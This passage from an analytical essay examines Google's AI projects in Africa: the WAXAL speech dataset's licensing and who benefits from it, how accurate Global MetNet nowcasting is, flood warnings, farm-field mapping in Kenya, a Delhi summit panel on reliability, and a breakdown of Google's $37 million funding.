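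The terms seem to have become looser after the launch. In early February, Hugging Face listed only the University of Ghana's data as CC-BY. The other partners used CC-BY-SA, a "share-alike" licence that requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to do so on the same terms. By March, Siyavora and Diack were describing the whole dataset as CC-BY. Under share-alike, a company that published an improved Luganda dataset would have had to let others reuse it in the same way. The requirement might not have extended to models trained on the data, because it is legally unsettled whether a trained model counts as an adapted version.

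### Who gains from open data

Walcott-Bryant argues that WAXAL gives African developers a foundation they would otherwise lack, and she has invited other institutions to share data. Ozibo argues that start-ups used to have to collect speech themselves, which is slow and expensive. Using open data also doesn't deplete it, so the Luganda recordings are just as useful to Makerere after Google trains a model on them.

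Chan and colleagues made the opposing argument five years earlier, about AI development in poorer countries generally. They argue that people who already have capital, strong research institutions and computing infrastructure are best placed to profit from AI. Collecting and labelling data is usually badly paid and teaches few skills, so bringing more people into that work doesn't change who profits. They cite Samasource, a data-labelling company whose workers earned about $8 a day while the company made $19 million in 2019. They want more attention to who leads AI development and less to how many people take part.

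They doubted that company laboratories would fix this. Of 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, 68% were outside the United States and only four were in Africa, yet 68% of the staff worked in the United States. Their question was whether local people could join management and help make strategic decisions.

WAXAL fits part of this description. Google and an American foundation funded it, and the data is most valuable to those best able to use it. Brittle Paper, an African literary site, asked whether local developers would have the computing power to compete with rich companies, and concluded that "infrastructure alone doesn't redistribute power".

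But the partners did much more than label data. They ran the collection, and their researchers co-authored the paper. The annotators earned well above the local hourly average. Siyavora and Diack list several studies that grew out of the partnership, including the first open dataset of Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering. Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere told Ozibo that her researchers now had the high-quality data they needed. Her praise is to be expected, since she is a partner in the project, but the published research is evidence of skills that ordinary labelling work doesn't build.

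Computing power is a more serious problem. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) puts the continent's share of the world's data centre capacity at under 1%. The specialised chips for training advanced models are scarce outside a few technology hubs, and power cuts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa. The paper also describes the emigration of skilled people as a continuing problem. Even a good product would have trouble reaching users, since only 36% of Africans were online in 2025, compared with 74% of people worldwide.

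This shortage matters less for adapting a speech model than for building one. Olufemi and colleagues trained their Omnilingual models on two high-end chips and released more than 100 of them. The most accurate type needs 10.5 gigabytes of memory and runs four to five times slower than real time on a single processor thread. A smaller type has an average error rate of 35%, only 3.5 points worse, but it runs four times faster than real time and needs 3.2 gigabytes, so a small company could afford to run it.

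A start-up would still depend on the foreign company that made the original model. The models that Olufemi and colleagues built from MMS, an older Meta system, keep Meta's ban on commercial use, even though the WAXAL data allows commercial use. Their Omnilingual models have no such restriction and are more accurate, so a start-up can use those for now. But Meta chose those terms, and nothing in WAXAL gives African developers a say in the next model's licence.

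Both sides can be right, because open speech data can leave African developers better off while helping large companies even more. Walcott-Bryant's statement is about the benefit to African developers, and the WaxalNet models are good early evidence for it. Chan and colleagues are concerned about the gap between those developers and large companies, which a free dataset could widen.

One reply is to fund uses as well as data. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a programme that ties its language projects to needs in health, farming and justice. Another is to point to African companies that already sell language technology. *Lelapa AI Adds Voice Generation and Looks Beyond Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Lelapa AI is adding synthetic speech and preparing to expand beyond the continent. Lelapa is the kind of business Walcott-Bryant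 hopes to see, but there is no sign that it came from WAXAL. Evidence that the dataset creates what she called "tangible economic opportunities" would have to come from companies that used it and found paying customers.

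## Weather, flood and farm tools and the partners they need

Walcott-Bryant has argued that Google needs local partners for its weather and farm tools, even though it can release a forecast or a map for a country without any. The tools start from satellite images, which already cover all of Africa, whereas building WAXAL required people in many places to record their speech.

She made the case on 10 April 2025 at CGIAR Science Week in Nairobi, a meeting of the publicly funded agricultural research partnership. The programme, CGIAR's *AI-Powered Innovation*, lists her and her colleague Abigail Annkah as the two keynote speakers at a session on AI in food and farming. According to a paraphrase by Ojanji and Dhulipala (2025) in *Report of CGIAR’s Digital Transformation Accelerator side event*, she told more than 200 people that the core technologies already existed and the focus must now shift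 to collaborative testing, data sharing and local implementation. This was a common view in the room, and the session's moderator, Shalini Gakhar of the International Rice Research Institute, had opened by saying that the remaining challenges were no longer mainly technical.

The claim is more accurate for some tools than others. Walcott-Bryant's list included flood forecasts for more than 90 countries and rain forecasts for all of Africa, but also drought forecasts that were still in early development.

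### How nowcasting works

Her main African example was nowcasting, or detailed local weather forecasting for the next few hours. In *Nowcasting on Search is bringing AI-powered weather forecasts to people across Africa* (2025), Brempong and Agrawal, two of the engineers, describe a farmer deciding whether to apply fertiliser that heavy rain might wash away.

Forecasters usually rely on ground radar for this, but Africa has 37 radar stations and North America has 291, about ten times as many for its size. In Delhi in 2026, Walcott-Bryant put the total for North America and Europe together at "about 300 or so" and said both would fit inside Africa. Together they are slightly larger than Africa, and North America alone has roughly 300 stations, so she probably understated the gap. Radars cost a lot to install and maintain. Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Operational Deep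 Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* that even where radars exist, outside organisations often can't get the data.

Their model, Global MetNet, uses satellites instead:

1. Seven geostationary satellites, each of which stays above the same part of the Earth, photograph the clouds in visible and infrared light. Google merges the pictures into a global image every 30 minutes.
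2. The model takes the three latest images, the height of the land, and the most recent global forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF.
3. For each square of about 5 km, it estimates how likely different amounts of rain are, in 15-minute steps for the next 12 hours.
4. Software turns these probabilities into a single forecast, and Google Search shows it to people who look up the weather.

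The team trained the model to relate clouds to rain using data from a NASA satellite that carries radar. The satellite scans a strip only 250 km wide and returns to the same place about every two and a half days, which is far too seldom for live forecasts. But more than four years of passes provided enough examples for training. The team also used ground radar data from the United States, Europe and Japan.

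Each forecast takes under a minute to produce, but the images are about an hour old when the model gets them, and the ECMWF forecast is 6 to 12 hours old. Convective rain, the kind that falls in showers and thunderstorms, can form and die out in less than 30 minutes. Any prediction of a storm that formed after the last image is only a guess.

The system still relies heavily on the older forecast, so it adds to conventional forecasting rather than replacing it. Accuracy fell mainly beyond six hours ahead when Agrawal and colleagues removed that forecast, and mainly in the first few hours when they removed the satellite images.

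### How accurate it is in Africa

Agrawal and colleagues score forecasts with the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose it rains in 50 squares, and a forecast correctly predicts rain in 30 of them, misses the other 20, and predicts rain in 10 dry ones. The score is 30 / (30 + 20 + 10), or 0.5. Correctly predicted dry squares don't count, so nobody can get a good score by predicting sunshine every day in a dry season.

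The main baseline was HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution global forecast. In a test covering June 2023 to May 2024, Global MetNet scored about 0.18 higher than HRES worldwide for drizzle in the first hour. In the invented example, that would mean catching 41 of the 50 wet squares with no extra false alarms. The team reported the scores for Africa only in a graph, which shows Global MetNet scoring higher than HRES at every rain rate and lead time.

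Part of this lead comes from speed. HRES takes about six hours to reach users, so the team compared Global MetNet's one-hour forecast with a seven-hour forecast from HRES. This reflects what users have available at the time, but HRES was never meant for nowcasting. Global MetNet also beat a tougher baseline, a version of the team's own model trained to correct HRES without satellite images, though the margin shrank as forecasts approached 12 hours ahead. The team did not test it against the simpler methods that extrapolate from satellite images, which forecasters in regions with little radar have begun to use.

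Another weakness of the African scores is that the team checked the forecasts against the same NASA satellite product the model had learned from, though for a later year. In the United States, Europe and Japan, the team could check them against ground radar, and the model did well. The satellite can't detect rain all the way down to the surface. In Ghana, satellite rainfall estimates have agreed only weakly with rain gauges over half-hour periods, although some mismatch is normal because a gauge measures one spot and a satellite measures an area.

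Agrawal and colleagues also write that the model "effectively eliminates the gap" in accuracy between the Global North and South under certain conditions. They compare the new model in the South with HRES in the North. Adding ground radar data, where available, further improved the new model's forecasts for the first six hours, but made no difference elsewhere. Satellites make up for some of Africa's missing radar, but there is still a case for building more.

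The paper's two African case studies are a West African thunderstorm that HRES almost entirely missed and a band of storms over Uganda, both on 24 April 2024. They illustrate what the model can do, but two storms on one day are little evidence of how often it performs that well.

Global MetNet also predicts heavy rain too often. The team prefers this to missing dangerous storms, which makes sense for storm warnings but less so for a farmer who keeps putting off fertilising because of rain that never comes. The balance can be adjusted, because the model produces probabilities and the team chose the cut-offs that gave the best overall score. Agronomists in Kenya could choose different cut-offs for fertiliser advice and check them against local rain gauges, which would be a good example of the joint testing that Walcott-Bryant asked for.

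Google has since used live satellite images in a general forecasting model, WeatherNext 3, which it released in August 2026. It trained the model partly on readings from weather stations. The station readings should tie forecasts more closely to conditions on the ground, but perhaps less so in Africa, where ground observations are limited.

### Flood warnings

Google's flood forecasting system began as a pilot in a small Indian village. By July 2025, according to Walcott-Bryant and Matias, it could forecast river floods up to seven days ahead in 41 African countries, covering 460 million people. For rivers without physical gauges, the system uses "virtual gauges" that the team created by analysing historical data with AI.

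The 460 million are people who live in areas with forecasts. A warning reaches them only if they see it on a phone or hear it from someone, and it helps only if they can move their animals, buy food or leave. Walcott-Bryant and Matias do not say how many people received a warning or acted on it. Manyika (2025), in *Turning AI’s Opportunity into Reality for Africa*, gives the same kind of count worldwide, more than 700 million people in over 100 countries.

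Some of Google's partners are working on the later steps. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, and the UN's humanitarian office were launching pilots that use the forecasts to help people in countries such as Nigeria before a flood arrives. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, gave another $2.1 million, partly so that GiveDirectly could also work with the new drought models. Walcott-Bryant and Matias call such cash "fast, cost-efficient", but they wrote as the pilots were starting and report no results. A good evaluation would compare families who got money before a flood with families who got it afterwards, and count the payments made for floods that never came.

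### Mapping fields in Kenya without Kenyan data

Annkah, rather than Walcott-Bryant, described a model that finds the edges of farm fields in satellite images, in the second keynote in Nairobi. In a 2022 Google survey, start-ups named the lack of detailed field maps as a major obstacle to helping small farmers, particularly in Africa.

Her team began in Rwanda, with a model Google had developed for outlining buildings. They trained it on labelled fields from Rwanda, India, Colombia and the United Kingdom, with a separate output layer for each country and type of land. To extend it to places without labels, they used a "student-teacher" method, in which a teacher model typically draws outlines on unlabelled images and a student model learns to reproduce them. The resulting model could predict field boundaries in Kenya, where the team had no training data.

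The method saves much of the labelling, but a student model can also learn its teacher's mistakes. A model trained on British hedges may not recognise a narrow footpath between two Kenyan plots. Annkah said that the model sometimes split single fields or merged several into one. Suppose two neighbours each farm half a hectare, but the map shows a single one-hectare field. A service that recommends fertiliser by area would tell each of them to buy twice as much as they need. If the map splits a field in two, the farmer may get advice for only half of it.

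Annkah said that her team sorted these failures into types and told users about them. Ojanji and Dhulipala's summary of her talk includes no error rate for Kenya. The team could estimate one without any Kenyan labels by training the model on three of the four countries and testing it on the fourth. In a similar test on WAXAL, speech models got worse at the language left out of training. Models may transfer better between countries' fields than between languages, but someone would still need to walk the edges of a sample of Kenyan fields with a GPS device to find out.

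Start-ups that tried the maps told Google they spent much less time mapping fields by hand. This is a useful sign of demand, though it comes from Google's partners. Google first released the data for India, with Rwanda and Kenya to follow. The feedback Annkah described also came from start-ups, and a farmer whose land is mapped incorrectly may not know the map exists.

### Trust and reliability in Delhi

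The "small AI" panel of 20 February 2026 was part of the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The World Bank's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) and the page of the organiser, Wadhwani AI, both list it for 3:30 pm. When the moderator asked how her team's work reached rural communities, Walcott-Bryant talked first about humility. She said she was a mother as well as a scientist, and that her team used the same health systems it was trying to improve, so it was building "for us" rather than for other people. She stressed getting out into communities and said Google would not "solve this whole problem alone".

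In Digital Watch's transcript, her remarks are more about attitude than method. She did not say how accurate a tool should be before people rely on it, or who should test it. When the moderator asked for an example, she described collecting speech data. When he asked whether people in Africa used Google's small open models, she said "Oh, yes" but did not name a project.

Other panellists spoke more directly about reliability. Zameer Brey of the Gates Foundation asked who would board a plane with a 95% or even a 99% chance of landing safely, and argued for working towards models with no errors. Antoine Tesniere, a French professor of medicine, replied that the fair comparison was with current care, which is often worse than people assume. Illango Patchamuthu of the World Bank warned that if a tool fails once, "the community is not going to believe it".

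Tesniere's standard is more sensible for nowcasting, because every rain forecast has errors and farmers will make decisions about the weather whether or not they have a forecast. The published tests favour Google's model by that standard. But Patchamuthu's warning also applies to the model, since a farmer who loses a day's work to a false alarm may ignore the next forecast, however good the model's average score is.

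The transcript also attributes a hopeful answer about "healthy competition" between technology companies to the moderator. Walcott-Bryant may have given it, because the question was for Google, Microsoft and the World Bank, and the speakers from Microsoft and the World Bank answered straight afterwards. The attribution is too uncertain to count the answer among her views.

At the Nairobi session, Andrea Gardeazábal Monsalve of the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center said that farmers in African trials found ChatGPT's advice plausible but too general, and did not trust it enough to act on it. She recommended adding local content, translating advice into local dialects, and letting farmers and advisers check and correct it. Her account supports Walcott-Bryant's call for local implementation, and suggests that farmers may not use a tool even when they find its advice plausible.

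### What the partners decide

Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally* breaks down the $37 million package, which includes money the company had already committed but not announced.

| Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI Collaborative: Food Security | $25 million |
| AI education and online safety in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa | $7 million |
| Masakhane African Languages AI Hub | $3 million |
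| AfriDSAI, University of Pretoria | $1 million |
| Wits MIND Institute | $1 million |

About two thirds of the money is for food security, which covers hunger forecasting, hardier crops and advice for small farmers. Direct research grants to universities total $2 million, or about 5%, and support graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Google does not say who chooses their research questions. Whitehead (2026), in *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, reports that lecturers from five South African universities have also joined a related teaching programme funded by Google.org.

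Governments have the most say when a tool helps with a decision that is already theirs. Rwanda's health ministry and the company SAND Technologies used Open Buildings, Google's map of 1.8 billion structures, to decide where to put health facilities. This is a stronger record of use than the malaria planner has, but the account comes from Google, which doesn't say whether the new sites improved access to care. In Ghana, the education ministry is a partner in trials of a Google model that assesses students' answers. The first trial involved 3,500 students in seven schools and the second 5,000 in 13, so the ministry has had a chance to see results before any national decision.

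Nowcasting gives governments less control. The forecasts go straight from Google to the person searching, and Google doesn't mention approval by any national weather service in its accounts of the launch. Agrawal and colleagues list better access to the technology for weather agencies in developing countries as future work. If Google predicts a dry afternoon and the national service warns of a storm, a fisherman has to decide which one to believe.

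Local scientists had a limited role too. On launch day, Brempong and Agrawal wrote that Google was "engaging with local scientific communities to further evaluate and improve" the forecasts. Google may have tested the forecasts with them earlier, but neither the launch post nor the technical paper reports a check against African rain gauges. If there was none, people began to rely on the forecasts before they had been validated locally.

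Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, defends moving quickly by arguing that the most profound risk of AI is "missed use", the loss of benefits it could have brought. This argument is persuasive for everyday rain forecasts, because the likely alternative in much of Africa was a forecast that did worse in every published comparison. It is less persuasive for crop insurance, one of the further uses Walcott-Bryant mentioned in Nairobi, because a wrong rainfall estimate could cost a family its payout. Local tests should come before AI forecasts are used for insurance.

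There is less evidence of benefit than of accuracy, and almost all of it comes from Google or its partners. Agrawal and colleagues report that Global MetNet serves "millions of users" on Search, but this figure is worldwide and doesn't count farmers separately. Since most Africans are still offline, many small farmers can't have seen the forecasts. Phone calls and text messages could reach more of them, and organisations at the Nairobi session were already testing both for farm advice in Kenya and India. Researchers could measure the benefit by sending the forecasts to farmers in randomly chosen villages and comparing their fertiliser losses and harvests with those in other villages.
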